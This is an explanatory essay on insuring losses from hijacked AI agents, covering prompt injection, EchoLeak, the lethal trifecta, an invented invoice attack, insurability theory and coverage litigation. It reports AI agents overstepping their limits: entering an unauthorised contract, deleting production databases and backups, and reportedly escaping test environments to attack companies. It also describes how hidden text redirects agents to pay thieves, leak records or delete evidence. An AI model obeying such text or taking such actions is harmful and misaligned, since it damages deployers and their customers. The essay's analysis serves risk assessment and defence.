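# Can insurance markets price the risk of hijacked AI agents?

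## How an agent is hijacked and what makes a loss insurable

Under a cyber insurance contract, a business pays a premium and the insurer covers part of its losses from computer crime or computer failure. Insurers have sold this cover for about three decades. AI agents are much newer. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by using tools, for example to send email, change records or pay bills. Businesses now connect agents to their inboxes, customer files and bank accounts, and an outsider who gets an agent to read the right text can sometimes make it act against its deployer, the organisation that put it to work. Whether insurers can cover losses from a hijacked agent at a price both sides can accept depends partly on how the attack works and partly on which kinds of loss are insurable.

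### Agents and ordinary software

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, define agents as systems that take a broad instruction in ordinary language, work out a plan and carry it out with little or no human oversight. (Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents and maintains a standard for them, so readers should allow for a commercial interest.)

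OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent handle an invoice. The employee checks it against the purchase order and the supplier's record, and asks someone when a detail looks odd. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when the invoice falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related emails, chooses among its tools and carries on when information is missing. In the guide's example, the agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoices can still be processed. The supplier and the sum may both be within its permissions, but nobody authorised it to enter a contract. Agents can do harm without an attacker, but attackers can also exploit the same flexibility.

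### Instructions and data in one stream

An agent runs on a language model, which reads the developer's instructions, the user's request and the documents for the task as a single sequence of text. The model processes this text as word fragments called tokens and predicts which token comes next. Nothing in that process reliably separates instructions from material the model is only meant to read. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means writing text that the model treats as instructions. The injection is indirect when the attacker hides the text in material the agent will read later, such as a web page or an invoice.

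*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a harmless example. A recruiter's software uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate adds hidden text to a CV instructing the model to approve it for interview. The candidate does this without access to the software.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls coining the name "prompt injection" for the attack's resemblance to SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. David C thinks the resemblance misleads people. Programmers can cure SQL injection by telling the database, separately from the text, which part is data, so that the database never runs that part as a command. A language model has no equivalent setting. Developers can train it to favour genuine instructions, mark off untrusted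 passages or run a detector over incoming text, and each of these lowers the odds of a successful attack. David C thinks the flaw may never go away completely, and that a language model may be unsuitable for a job where the firm cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Willison is scornful of products that advertise catching 95 per cent of attacks. Repeated attempts can defeat such products. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 14 times has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once, and one who tries 50 times has a 92 per cent chance. Real attackers can do better because they learn from failures and can keep rewording their instructions. Making many attempts also takes little effort. Microsoft (2026) described a conventional fraud aimed at human accounts departments, in which one actor sent over a million emails impersonating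 chief executives and asking for payments of nearly $50,000.

Models have changed a good deal since Willison and David C wrote, but the weakness remains. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days, all through the same underlying flaw.

### EchoLeak

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching the emails and files they can open. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by the middle of 2024. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email from a stranger could make Copilot leak confidential data without anyone clicking on anything. When an employee later asked about company business, Copilot retrieved the stranger's email along with internal files, followed the instructions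 hidden in the email, and produced an answer that sent private data to an outside server as soon as it appeared on screen. The researchers got past all three of the defences Microsoft had in place, including a classifier built to detect prompt injection.

Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. Microsoft deployed the full fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711.

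Nobody has recorded a loss from EchoLeak. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a real target. Three days after the disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated exploitation "none" and technical impact "total", according to the entry in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. Attacks may have gone undetected, since a victim would have noticed at most a broken image. For an underwriter, the person at an insurer who decides whether to accept a risk and on what terms, EchoLeak shows that a hijacking could be severe but is almost no help in estimating how often one happens.

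Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind in a production system, which is debatable because Willison lists similar data-stealing flaws in commercial products going back to ChatGPT in April 2023. Vendors fixed almost all of those flaws promptly after researchers reported them, so the list doesn't fill the gap in the loss record.

Criminals have begun trying to make money with this method. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) described an invoice email that another security company, Barracuda, presented as a real-world example. Its hidden text instructed the AI summarising the inbox to add a fake priority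 task, a change to a supplier's payment details, so that an employee might wire the money to the attacker. Later that month, the email security vendor Sublime Security reported on an invoice-fraud campaign with prompt injection aimed at email agents. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) put the number of confirmed victims at a handful as of May. All these companies sell defences against such attacks and have little reason to understate the threat, which makes the low count more believable.

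### The lethal trifecta and the rule of two

If a deployer cannot rule out injection, the damage depends on what the agent can do afterwards. Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside the "lethal trifecta". An attacker who wants to steal data needs all three: untrusted content to reach the agent, private data to take, and an outside channel to send it through. Vendors usually fixed the flaws on Willison's list by closing the outside channel. A business that combines tools from several vendors can recreate the trifecta by accident, and then no single vendor can fix it.

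Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the observation into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it can process untrustworthy input;
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should run only if a person, or some other reliable check, approves what it does. Meta's travel assistant, for instance, reads the open web and holds a customer's private details, so it asks for confirmation before it books a room or pays a deposit.

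The words "change state" in Meta's rule matter for insurance because they cover payments. Willison's trifecta is about stolen data, and a thief can take money without getting any data out. Meta acknowledges that the rule has limits, because people click through warnings without reading them and an agent that satisfies the rule can still make mistakes or pass on false information.

### The invoice example

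In a hypothetical example, a firm's agent reads supplier invoices, consults customer records, sends email and releases payments of up to $250,000. The agent reads hidden text in one invoice and, as a result, pays $240,000 to a thief and emails out 40,000 customer records. The leaked records cost the firm another $600,000, or $15 per record, bringing the total loss to $840,000.

The firm's cyber policy has a limit of $5 million, which is the most the insurer will pay. The firm bears the first $50,000 of a loss, called the retention. Payment fraud has a lower cap of $250,000, called a sublimit.

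The agent breaks the rule of two because it reads text from outsiders, can reach customer records and the payment system, and can send both money and email. Requiring a person to approve every payment to a new bank account would probably have stopped the $240,000 transfer, but the customer records would still have gone out by email. The invented agent makes the transfer itself, whereas in Barracuda's invoice email an employee still had to make it.

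### Pooling, price and behaviour

An insurer collects a premium from many firms and pays the few that have losses. To keep the sums easy, suppose that one firm in a hundred suffers the $840,000 loss in a given year and that the insurer covers all of it. The expected loss is the probability times the size of the loss, or $8,400 per firm per year. Without insurance, each firm would lose either nothing or $840,000 that year, and insurance replaces that gamble with a steady cost.

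Pooling works because the average loss per firm becomes more predictable as the group grows. For one firm, the standard deviation of the yearly loss (roughly, how far it typically falls from the average) is about $83,600. For the average across *n* independent firms, the standard deviation is that figure divided by the square root of *n*. With 100 firms it is about $8,400, as large as the expected loss, and a bad year could ruin the insurer. With 10,000 firms it is about $840.

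The premium has to exceed the expected loss. The difference, called the loading, pays for staff, sales and profit, and includes a margin for bad years and for the chance that the insurer has misjudged the odds. If the expected loss is $8,400 and the insurer charges $12,000, the loading is $3,600. The loss ratio, which is claims and claims costs divided by premiums, should then be about 70 per cent.

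Insurers also buy insurance from reinsurers, which take on part of an insurer's losses in return for part of the premium and so spread them over a wider area and more capital. *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era*, by the reinsurer Swiss Re, describes the purpose of cyber reinsurance as managing volatility and accumulation, the build-up of many policies that one event could hit at once.

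Two kinds of behaviour can make this calculation wrong. The first is adverse selection, the tendency of worse risks to buy more cover when the insurer cannot tell them from better ones. Suppose half the firms check their agents' payments and have a yearly loss probability of 0.5 per cent, while the other half don't and have a probability of 1.5 per cent. The expected yearly loss is $4,200 for a careful firm and $12,600 for a careless one, so the average is still $8,400. At a uniform price of $12,000, the careful firms pay nearly three times their expected loss, and many will leave. The insurer keeps the careless firms and loses money on them, because their expected loss is higher than the premium.

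Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once a loss is insured. For example, a firm with a new policy might raise its agent's payment ceiling to save staff time. The usual remedy is a retention. The firm in the invoice example would pay the first $50,000 of any covered loss itself, which gives it some reason to keep checking.

### Six criteria, and an attacker who adapts

In 1982 Baruch Berliner proposed eight criteria for whether a risk is insurable: the randomness of the loss, the maximum possible loss, the average loss, the exposure to loss, information asymmetry, the premium, the limits of cover and compatibility with public policy. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what insurers publicly offer and exclude, condenses these to six. It includes average loss and exposure in assessability, the limits of cover in a bounded maximum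 loss, and public policy mostly in the test of intentional acts. It lists independence of losses as a separate criterion but unfortunately not information asymmetry, on which adverse selection depends.

| Criterion | What it requires in the invoice example |
|---|---|
| Randomness (fortuity) | The firm neither planned the loss nor knew it was coming |
| Assessable probability and severity | An underwriter can estimate how often such losses occur and what they cost |
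| Independent losses | A loss at this firm does not go together with losses at other policyholders |
| Bounded maximum loss | The worst case has a ceiling the insurer can survive |
| Economic feasibility | The firm can afford a premium that covers the insurer's costs |
| No intentional act or moral hazard | The firm did not cause the loss on purpose and stays careful once insured |

A deliberate, adapting attacker does the most harm to assessability. Past hailstorms are a fair guide to future ones because the process behind them changes slowly, whereas a thief changes methods according to what works. The agents being attacked change too. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task agents can complete unaided doubles roughly every four months, and they expect models built on past claims to lag behind. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*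 (2026) reports that the short claims history makes AI-driven losses hard to price, and Swiss Re describes AI-related cyber claims as limited so far.

Severity is easier to assess than frequency because the deployer controls much of it. OpenAI recommends asking for an agent's "maximum completed effect", meaning the most consequential thing it can do before an independent decision intervenes. For the invoice agent, that is at least one $250,000 payment. An underwriter can use that figure without predicting how skilled attackers will be next year, but the limit applies to each payment and doesn't cap the total paid in a day.

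Losses are also less independent across firms, because hidden text is easy to copy and wording that works on one agent may work on others that run on the same model. Attackers therefore have a strong incentive to look for weaknesses that many firms share. According to Trout and colleagues, three model providers account for over 80 per cent of deployments. Even a slight correlation between firms' losses removes much of the benefit of pooling. If the losses of any two firms have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average loss in a pool of n firms is the single-firm figure multiplied by √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With ρ at just 0.01, the standard deviation for a pool of 10,000 firms is about $8,400 per firm, no better than for 100 independent firms, and adding more firms barely reduces it. Leung and colleagues regard this concentration on a few models as the one new frontier of insurability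 that AI has opened.

Hijacking meets the randomness criterion better than one might expect. Insurers have long covered burglary and forgery, which are deliberate, because randomness is judged from the policyholder's side. The same reasoning applies to the criterion on intentional acts, so the thief's intention does not count against the firm. Agents that combine all three dangerous abilities are a harder case. Leung and colleagues treat this combination, the lethal trifecta, as a design fault that makes an agent exploitable by construction, so they want "controls before coverage". That seems right for the invoice agent as it stands. But it cannot be the whole answer if David C is right that no control removes the risk entirely, because somebody must still bear the losses that remain after every sensible precaution.

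The insurer partly controls the other two criteria. A $5 million limit caps the loss on one policy, but it doesn't cap the total loss when a thousand policies are hit together. Feasibility depends on everything above it in the table, because an insurer that is unsure of the odds adds a larger loading to the premium, and if the loading is large enough, the firm would rather keep the risk.

### The size of the cyber market

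Any cover for hijacked agents will draw on a fairly small pool of premiums. Swiss Re projects worldwide cyber premiums of $16.4 billion in 2026, about two-thirds of it from North America, and $17.1 billion in 2027. Munich Re's *Global Cyber Risk and Insurance Survey 2026* (2026) estimated the market at nearly $15 billion in 2025. Allianz (2026) put all property and casualty premiums that year at €2,320 billion, so cyber was well under 1 per cent of the total.

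Munich Re expects the cyber insurance market to reach around $28 billion by 2030, which would require growth of about 13 per cent a year from 2025. Swiss Re has measured growth of about 5 per cent a year since 2022, and at that pace the market would reach only about $20 billion. Munich Re has an interest in the higher forecast because it is the market leader, with $1.7 billion of cyber premiums in 2025, according to an interview it published itself. Prices have fallen for four years running, by around 13 per cent in 2025 and 5 per cent in 2026 on Swiss Re's figures, because insurers are offering more cover than businesses want to buy. An underwriter who wants to charge extra for covering agents has to do so while competitors are cutting prices.

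Large firms are much more likely than small ones to have cyber insurance. Swiss Re estimates that 60 to 70 per cent of large corporations have it, compared with 40 to 50 per cent of mid-sized firms, 10 to 20 per cent of small and medium-sized ones and 5 to 10 per cent of the very smallest. Unless small firms that deploy agents are unusually well insured, most of them have no cyber policy to claim on when they receive an invoice like the one in the invented example.

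## Whether an existing policy pays

A firm whose agent has paid a thief will turn first to the policies it already holds. Insurers wrote most of these without agents in mind, so any protection they give is silent cover, which may exist because the policy neither names nor excludes the cause of loss. Whether a policy pays depends mainly on its trigger, the event that must happen before the insurer owes money. Trout and colleagues expect silent cover for agents to lead to legal battles between insurers and their customers.

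As of early December, no insurance claim over a hijacked agent is publicly known to have been filed or decided, although Rosanes (2026) wrote in July, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, that disputes "may already be forming". The nearest evidence is how courts have interpreted similar policy wording in cases where criminals deceived people.

### The four policies

The firm in the invoice example might claim under four kinds of policy. Cyber cover usually depends on terms such as "security failure", "privacy event" and "unauthorized access", whose definitions vary a good deal between policies, according to Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026). A crime policy covers stolen money, often under separate clauses for computer fraud, in which someone tampers with the firm's systems or data, and social engineering fraud, in which someone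 tricks the staff into paying. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* describes technology errors and omissions (E&O) cover as insurance for negligence in the products or services a technology company provides. General liability covers injury and property damage that the firm causes to others.

| Policy | Usual trigger | The $240,000 payment | The $600,000 records leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Security failure, unauthorised access or privacy event | Arguable, under a payment-fraud clause capped at $250,000 | Good prospects if disclosure alone is enough, arguable if the policy requires unauthorised access |
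| Crime | Computer fraud or a deceived employee | Arguable | Doubtful |
| Technology E&O | A negligent error in a product or service for others | No | Only if the firm ran the agent as a service |
| General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury | No | Remote |

General liability is the easiest to rule out. The $240,000 was the firm's own money, and a liability policy pays only what the firm owes to other people. A leak of customer records causes no bodily injury or property damage. Since January 2026, US insurers have also been able to add a standard exclusion for generative AI to these policies.

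Technology E&O also fails, because the agent was paying the firm's own bills. If the firm paid bills on behalf of clients, a client could sue it for negligence, and the policy might then pay. Even then, the insurer could argue that the loss was a cyber loss. The law firm Traub Lieberman describes a dispute in which Galey Consulting directed another company, Monroe, to wire $673,384 to what turned out to be a fraudster's account. Monroe sued for professional negligence and didn't allege that email or wire fraud had played any part, while Galey's underwriters asked a court to declare that an exclusion for cyber events removed any cover. Fenwick calls this "classification risk", meaning that two claimants with the same facts may get different answers because they describe the facts differently.

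Insurers are reluctant to say which policy pays for which loss. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a September study by the insurer AXA XL and the security consultancy S-RM, which sets out four loss scenarios: deepfake payment fraud, an AI-related data breach, a defective output that harms a third party, and an outage at a critical AI provider. The study finds that each scenario involves different policies but doesn't name them. The invoice hijack combines payment fraud with a data breach, so the firm may have to argue two separate claims over the same email.

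### Planted text and unauthorised access

The thief in the example sent an invoice to the firm's address for invoices and never logged in to anything. The agent then acted with valid credentials and tools it had permission to use. In *Deepfakes and Insurance Policy Hot Takes* (2025), a podcast from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Jeremy King calls prompt injection a prime example of a new grey area, because the attacker gets protected data without any breach or unauthorised access. King belongs to a group that argues for policyholders, so his doubt about coverage is worth taking seriously. Leung and colleagues also treat as unsettled whether prompt injection counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System".

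The firm's best reply is that the thief did gain access to the customer records. The firm allowed strangers to send it email, but it never allowed them to read 40,000 customer files, and the thief used the agent to reach them. An insurer might compare the agent to a clerk who believes a convincing letter and posts a file to a fraudster. The clerk has made a mistake, but the fraudster has not gained access to the building.

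Coalition, a cyber insurer, describes a hospital whose patient-query system leaks health information after a prompt injection. It calls the leak a security failure, which favours the hospital's claim, but warns that traditional cyber cover may be inadequate without clear wording. Coalition sells policies with explicit AI wording, so it has a reason to stress this gap.

Other triggers don't require unauthorised access. If a policy defines a privacy event as any disclosure of personal data, however caused, the firm needs to show only that the records were disclosed. Some fraud clauses are also broad enough to cover a hijack. A cyber policy from HSB Specialty defined computer crime to include the "fraudulent or unauthorized input" of electronic data by an outsider. Hidden text in an invoice fits that definition fairly well, since it is data that an outsider supplied to commit fraud. A firm with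 HSB's wording would have a much stronger claim than one that suffered the same hijack under a policy requiring unauthorised access.

### Whether the agent's payment is a "direct" result of fraud

HSB's wording was at issue in the litigation now known as *Office of the Special Deputy Receiver v. Hartford*. The Office is an Illinois non-profit that administers the estates of failed insurance companies. *Brief and Required Short Appendix of Appellant*, by its lawyers Gail and Walling (2025), describes how fraudsters tricked the Office's chief financial officer into typing an email password into a fake login page in June 2021. The fraudsters changed the inbox rules so that they could read and divert incoming mail, then wrote from the officer's account to colleagues, who made eight wire transfers totalling $6,849,228. The Office got $2,870,500 back from its bank and tried to claim the rest, nearly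 $4 million, from two insurers.

HSB accepted that its social engineering clause applied, but that clause had a $250,000 sublimit. The computer fraud clause could pay more and covered loss "as a direct result of Computer Crimes". HSB argued that the loss was not direct because employees had made the transfers. In March 2025, a federal district court refused to dismiss the claim, according to Simpson Thacher's *Illinois Court Addresses Scope Of Coverage For Losses* (2025). The judge noted that few steps and little time separated the hacking from the loss. The judge also reasoned that sending an email involves putting electronic data into a computer system, and that each transfer was a direct response to such an email.

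The court ruled only that the Office had pleaded enough for its claim to proceed. It permanently dismissed the claims against HSB that July, so no court made a final decision on what "direct" meant.

Hartford, the other insurer, won. Its policy also had a computer fraud clause, but a separate exclusion ruled out cover for transfers that the policyholder made in good faith, relying on a fraudulent instruction "sent to the Insured through electronic mail". The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal on 18 June 2026, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary of *Office of the Special Deputy Receiver v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (2026). Carlton Fields' *Seventh Circuit Finds That Fraudulent, Hacker-Directed Employee Transfers Not Covered* reports that the judges held that the exclusion depended on who received the email, so it applied even when the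 email came from inside the organisation. They also held that the computer fraud clause could still cover frauds in which nobody relied on an emailed instruction.

Simpson Thacher's *Email Phishing Scams and Computer Fraud Coverage* finds that courts are likely to deny computer fraud cover when someone took one or more further steps between the first computer contact and the loss of the money. With the invoice agent, there may be no such person, because the agent reads the hidden text and makes the payment itself, perhaps within seconds. The agent's payment is also more direct than the eight wires on the Illinois judge's two measures, the number of links and the time between them. The insurer can still argue that the agent was acting for the firm, so its choice to pay was the firm's own intervening step. Under wording like HSB's, the firm seems to have the stronger argument, though a stricter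 court could disagree.

Some clauses cover only transfers made without the company's knowledge, and an agent may also make that requirement easier to meet. Lichtenstein (2020), in *Lack of Knowledge Requirement Nixes Coverage for Social Engineering Fraud*, discusses Mississippi Silicon, which paid a criminal who had posed as its supplier and sent false bank details. A federal court held that only the social engineering clause applied, because the computer and funds transfer clauses required that the company not know about the transfer, and Mississippi Silicon's staff knew they were paying. If an agent pays at night and no employee finds out until morning, the firm can more plausibly say it did not know. This argument would fail if a court treated whatever the agent had processed as the firm's knowledge.

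Courts have sometimes read "direct" broadly. Anderson Kill's *MF Global Victory For Fidelity Insurance Policyholders* (2023) describes a 2012 case in which the retailer Retail Ventures had suffered a data theft. The Sixth Circuit read "resulting directly from" as ordinary proximate cause, so the fraud did not have to be the last step before the loss. Retail Ventures recovered what it spent reimbursing fraudulent card charges and dealing with a federal inquiry. If other courts followed that reading, the invoice firm's crime policy might also pay some of the $600,000.

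*Southwest Airlines v. Liberty* concerned a still looser causal phrase, "but for". Southwest's computers failed in July 2016, and three days of disruption affected about 475,000 customers. Liberty had sold the airline $10 million of cover for losses above $50 million and argued that the covered losses had never reached that level. The policy paid costs that Southwest would not have incurred "but for" a material interruption. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Federal Court Hands Cyber Policyholders Major Win* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal district court in Texas read the phrase as "except for". Such wording would help the invoice firm count costs such as notifying customers, because the number of decisions the agent made along the way would not matter. But the phrase applies only after an interruption has triggered the cover, and the hijacked agent did not cause one.

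### Cover written for deceived employees

Social engineering clauses seem closest to the invoice example but may fit it worst. The clause in *Gore, Kilpatrick & Dambrino, PLLC v. Spinnaker Insurance Company* (2026), which the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi decided on 31 March, shows why. In May 2024 a man calling himself David Casteel, of Brooks Machinery, hired the Gore law firm to collect a debt. The firm received a cheque for $158,850, apparently from the debtor, and wired $158,425 to the client's account before the cheque came back unpaid. The real David Casteel had never contacted the firm, and the debt did not exist.

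Spinnaker's policy covered a transfer that resulted directly from an employee's "good faith reliance upon an instruction transmitted via email". An imposter had to have sent the email, and it had to appear to come from someone who exchanged goods or services with the firm or had a contract to do so. The real Casteel had never been a client, so the email did not appear to come from one. The fraudster had signed the fee agreement himself, but the judge reasoned that he could not be both the client and someone impersonating the client. The judge found the wording clear and dismissed the claim.

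The same clause raises several problems when applied to the agent. The firm avoids Gore's difficulty if the thief copied a genuine supplier's invoice, but probably not if the thief invented a supplier. An invoice uploaded through a supplier portal is not an email. The most serious problem is that no employee relied on anything, and a judge who would not treat a fraudster as a client is unlikely to treat software as an employee.

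A firm whose policy combined Spinnaker's cover with Hartford's exclusion might lose on both. If an agent cannot rely on an instruction in good faith for the purpose of cover, the firm could argue that it cannot do so for the purpose of the exclusion either. But Spinnaker's cover referred to an employee's reliance, while Hartford's exclusion referred to a transfer by "the Insured", and a court could take that to include the firm's software.

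The firm may have another route to coverage if the invoice copied a real debt, because the actual supplier will still want its $240,000. Lion Specialty's *Three Courts Rulings. Wild Challenges To Your Policy Language* describes two cases, *Kane* in New Mexico and *Connelly* in Washington state, in which people who had not been paid demanded their money from the policyholder. Both courts found the word "for" ambiguous and allowed these demands to proceed as claims "for" a security breach under the liability part of a cyber policy. That would help the firm only if the hijack was a security breach, which again depends on what counts as access.

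### Whether the agent's act is the firm's own intentional act

Insurance does not pay for harm that a policyholder does on purpose, but the test is whether the firm meant to lose the money. An insurer could argue that the firm meant its agent to pay invoices and that the agent paid one, but this argument is weak. The Office's employees also meant to make their eight transfers, and so did Gore. HSB, Hartford and Spinnaker contested causes and definitions, and none of their reported arguments treated an employee's deliberate transfer as an intentional loss.

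A narrower version of the argument, based on HSB's definition of computer crime, is harder to dismiss. The definition required an input by someone other than the insured organisation, and the agent that entered the payment belonged to that organisation. The claim succeeds only if the thief's hidden text counts as the input. The Illinois judge's reasoning supports that reading, because the judge treated the fraudulent emails as the crime and the transfers as their result. In the Illinois case, though, the fraudsters had broken into an account before they sent any emails.

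An insurer could also argue that a firm accepted the consequences when it gave an agent untrusted input, private data and the power to make payments. But carelessness doesn't amount to intent, and insurers more often deal with it by asking questions and setting conditions before they issue the policy.

### Losses with no attacker

Losses that an agent causes on its own are harder to fit into a cyber policy than losses from a hijacked agent. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes how a coding agent at PocketOS, a software company, deleted the production databases and their backups in nine seconds in April 2026. The most recent surviving copy was three months old. The agent had used a valid access token with too many permissions, and no outsider was involved. Salangsang argues that cyber wording assumes an intruder, so an agent that deletes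 records with its own credentials may not trigger any coverage.

The same problem arose on a larger scale in mid-2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that some of their agents had escaped controlled test environments and attacked companies without direct human instruction. A Reuters report that Claims Journal carried in August said the incidents had caused no reported damage. California's attorney general nevertheless sued OpenAI in November, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Models' Attacks on Hugging Face, Other Companies* (Jones, 2026). *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (Thomas, 2026) reported a criminal investigation into what Arizona called the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI".

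Whether such an incident has an attacker depends on which company is claiming. If somebody else's runaway agent breaks into a company's systems, that company has suffered an ordinary intrusion. In *Insurance and the Evolving AI Landscape*, King argues that the usual trigger for a security breach does not require a human attacker. The organisation that deployed the agent has a weaker claim, because nobody broke into its systems.

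Industry executives told Reuters much the same. Serene Davis of the insurer QBE said that a cyber policy still covers losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs Armilla, a specialist in AI cover, said cyber policies would "absolutely" pay for some agent losses. He said the harder cases have no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of credentials. Jenny Soubra of Verisk, which supplies data and standard policy forms to insurers, said some insurers may treat a costly decision by an agent working as designed as a non-cyber event. MSIG's Ryan Kratz expects insurers to keep reviewing their wording, and Beazley said it was developing new cover as new AI risks appeared. Armilla sells cover for the cases Ramakrishnan calls harder, but QBE, which sells ordinary cyber cover, makes nearly the same distinction.

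The invoice hijack falls between the two groups. Unlike the PocketOS deletion, it was caused by a criminal, but neither incident involved unauthorised use of credentials. If the agent had instead misread a bank account number and sent the $240,000 to a stranger, the firm would have lost the same amount, but its crime policy would almost certainly not pay because there was no fraud. Whether the policy pays can therefore depend on proving that the hidden text existed and that the agent acted on it.

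### Proving a hijack

The policyholder bears the burden of that proof, as the Mississippi court noted in Gore's case. An ordinary payment record won't be enough, because it shows only that a valid credential made a permitted payment, and the misread account number would leave the same record. Joani Green of S-RM, whom Hinton quotes, warns that traditional logs may not explain what happened when prompts, retrieved documents or agent actions are involved.

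Morgan Lewis advises firms to keep records of an agent's instructions, permissions and decisions, and of any human approvals. For the invoice example, a good file would contain:

- the original email and invoice, with the hidden text intact;
- the full text that the model received, including the firm's own instructions, and the version of the model;
- each use of a tool, with its time and details, such as the thief's account number and the search that returned 40,000 records;
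- the outgoing email, and any approval that a person gave.

The order of events matters most. If the agent looked up the thief's account number only after reading the invoice, and the number appears in the hidden text, the firm has strong evidence of a hijack.

Some of this evidence may lie outside the firm. Trout and colleagues point out that an attacker can plant instructions on a web page that later changes or disappears. An invoice in the firm's own mailbox is easier to preserve, but if the agent can delete email, the attacker could use hidden text to instruct it to delete the invoice. Investigators can run the same text through the model again, but models do not always give the same output twice, so failing to reproduce the hijack would not disprove it.

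The *Southwest* ruling helps policyholders a little. The judge held that, under Texas insurance law, an insurer cannot avoid liability by later citing missing information that did not affect its decision. An insurer that rejected the invoice claim because it saw no unauthorised access could not easily cite incomplete logs afterwards. The ruling would not help a firm whose claim failed because the firm had no logs.

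Keeping complete records also carries a risk for the firm. The log it uses to prove the hijack to the insurer will also show the 40,000 customers that nobody was checking the agent's email. Trout and colleagues report that in cyber insurance, companies have hidden what their investigators find because they fear creating evidence of negligence.

### Recovering the money from someone else

An insurer that has paid a claim can usually take over the policyholder's right to sue whoever caused the loss (subrogation), but thieves are hard to find and seldom worth suing. The Office of the Special Deputy Receiver recovered about 42 per cent of its money through its bank, so calling the bank quickly may recover more than a lawsuit. A bank can't recover stolen data, such as 40,000 customer records.

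That leaves the model provider and the software vendor. The insurer gets only the rights that the firm had, so if the firm accepted a low cap on the provider's liability, the cap also applies to the insurer. Morgan Lewis advises companies to compare the indemnities in their contracts (promises to cover another party's losses) with who actually controls the credentials, configuration, monitoring and incident response. In the invoice example, the firm controlled most of these. It gave the agent all three dangerous powers and let it pay a new account without approval. The weakness in the provider's model was well known, so a court might find it hard to call it a hidden defect.

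A claim against a vendor looks more promising when the vendor controlled the whole product. With EchoLeak, Microsoft ran both the defences that failed and the servers where it later installed the fix. A firm that had lost data that way could at least point to a specific flaw it could not fix itself.

Many agents combine a provider's model with another company's software and the deployer's own settings, so the insurer must show whose part failed. Trout and colleagues suggest running the prompts on the model without the surrounding software, and checking the documents the agent retrieved and the instructions the deployer wrote. They expect few claims to be large enough to justify this work, and an $840,000 claim may well be too small.

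California has sued OpenAI, accusing it of developing a dangerous product, and a judgment against the company could make it easier to hold providers responsible for what their models do. But the case concerns attacks by OpenAI's own models, and a provider could argue that the judgment doesn't apply when a customer's agent follows a thief's instructions.

### What the firm would collect

The $240,000 payment is just within the cyber policy's $250,000 sublimit for payment fraud. If the policy covers both parts of the loss as a single incident, the firm therefore collects $840,000 less the $50,000 retention, or $790,000. Under other readings of the policy, the firm would collect very different amounts.

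| How the policy treats the loss | Firm collects | Firm bears |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both parts covered, one retention | $790,000 | $50,000 |
| Both parts covered, a separate retention for each | $740,000 | $100,000 |
| Both parts covered, but with a $500,000 cap on AI losses | $500,000 | $340,000 |
| Records leak covered, payment not | $550,000 | $290,000 |
| Payment covered, records leak not | $190,000 | $650,000 |
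| Trigger not met | $0 | $840,000 |

The $500,000 cap follows an example from Salangsang, who warns that endorsements naming AI can have limits far below the policy's headline figure. The table subtracts the retention from the loss before applying the cap.

Of the partial results, $550,000 seems the most likely. Disclosure of personal data is a familiar cyber loss, and some policy wordings cover it regardless of how it happened. The payment, however, has to fit a fraud clause, and the most obvious one may require that an employee was deceived. A separate crime policy might make up the difference if its computer fraud clause is broad enough, though it would probably have its own retention.

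The payment sublimit would matter more if the agent had made several payments. Three transfers of $240,000 before anyone noticed would total $720,000, and the policy would pay at most $250,000. This is why the Office fought to have its loss covered under HSB's computer fraud clause instead of its social engineering clause.

Delay also reduces what a disputed claim is worth. The Office lost its money in June 2021, and it lost its appeal against Hartford in June 2026. Southwest was still in court in January 2026 over a computer failure in 2016. An airline can wait that long for $10 million, but a smaller firm that needs its $790,000 to stay in business may have to settle for less.

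## How exclusions are written and fought over

Even when a loss meets a policy's trigger, the insurer can refuse to pay if an exclusion applies. Once the policyholder has shown that the loss falls within the cover, the insurer has to prove that the exclusion applies. American courts generally read exclusions narrowly and resolve real ambiguity in the policyholder's favour, since the insurer chose the words. The best-known test of old wording against a new kind of attack is the litigation over NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017.

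### NotPetya and the war exclusion

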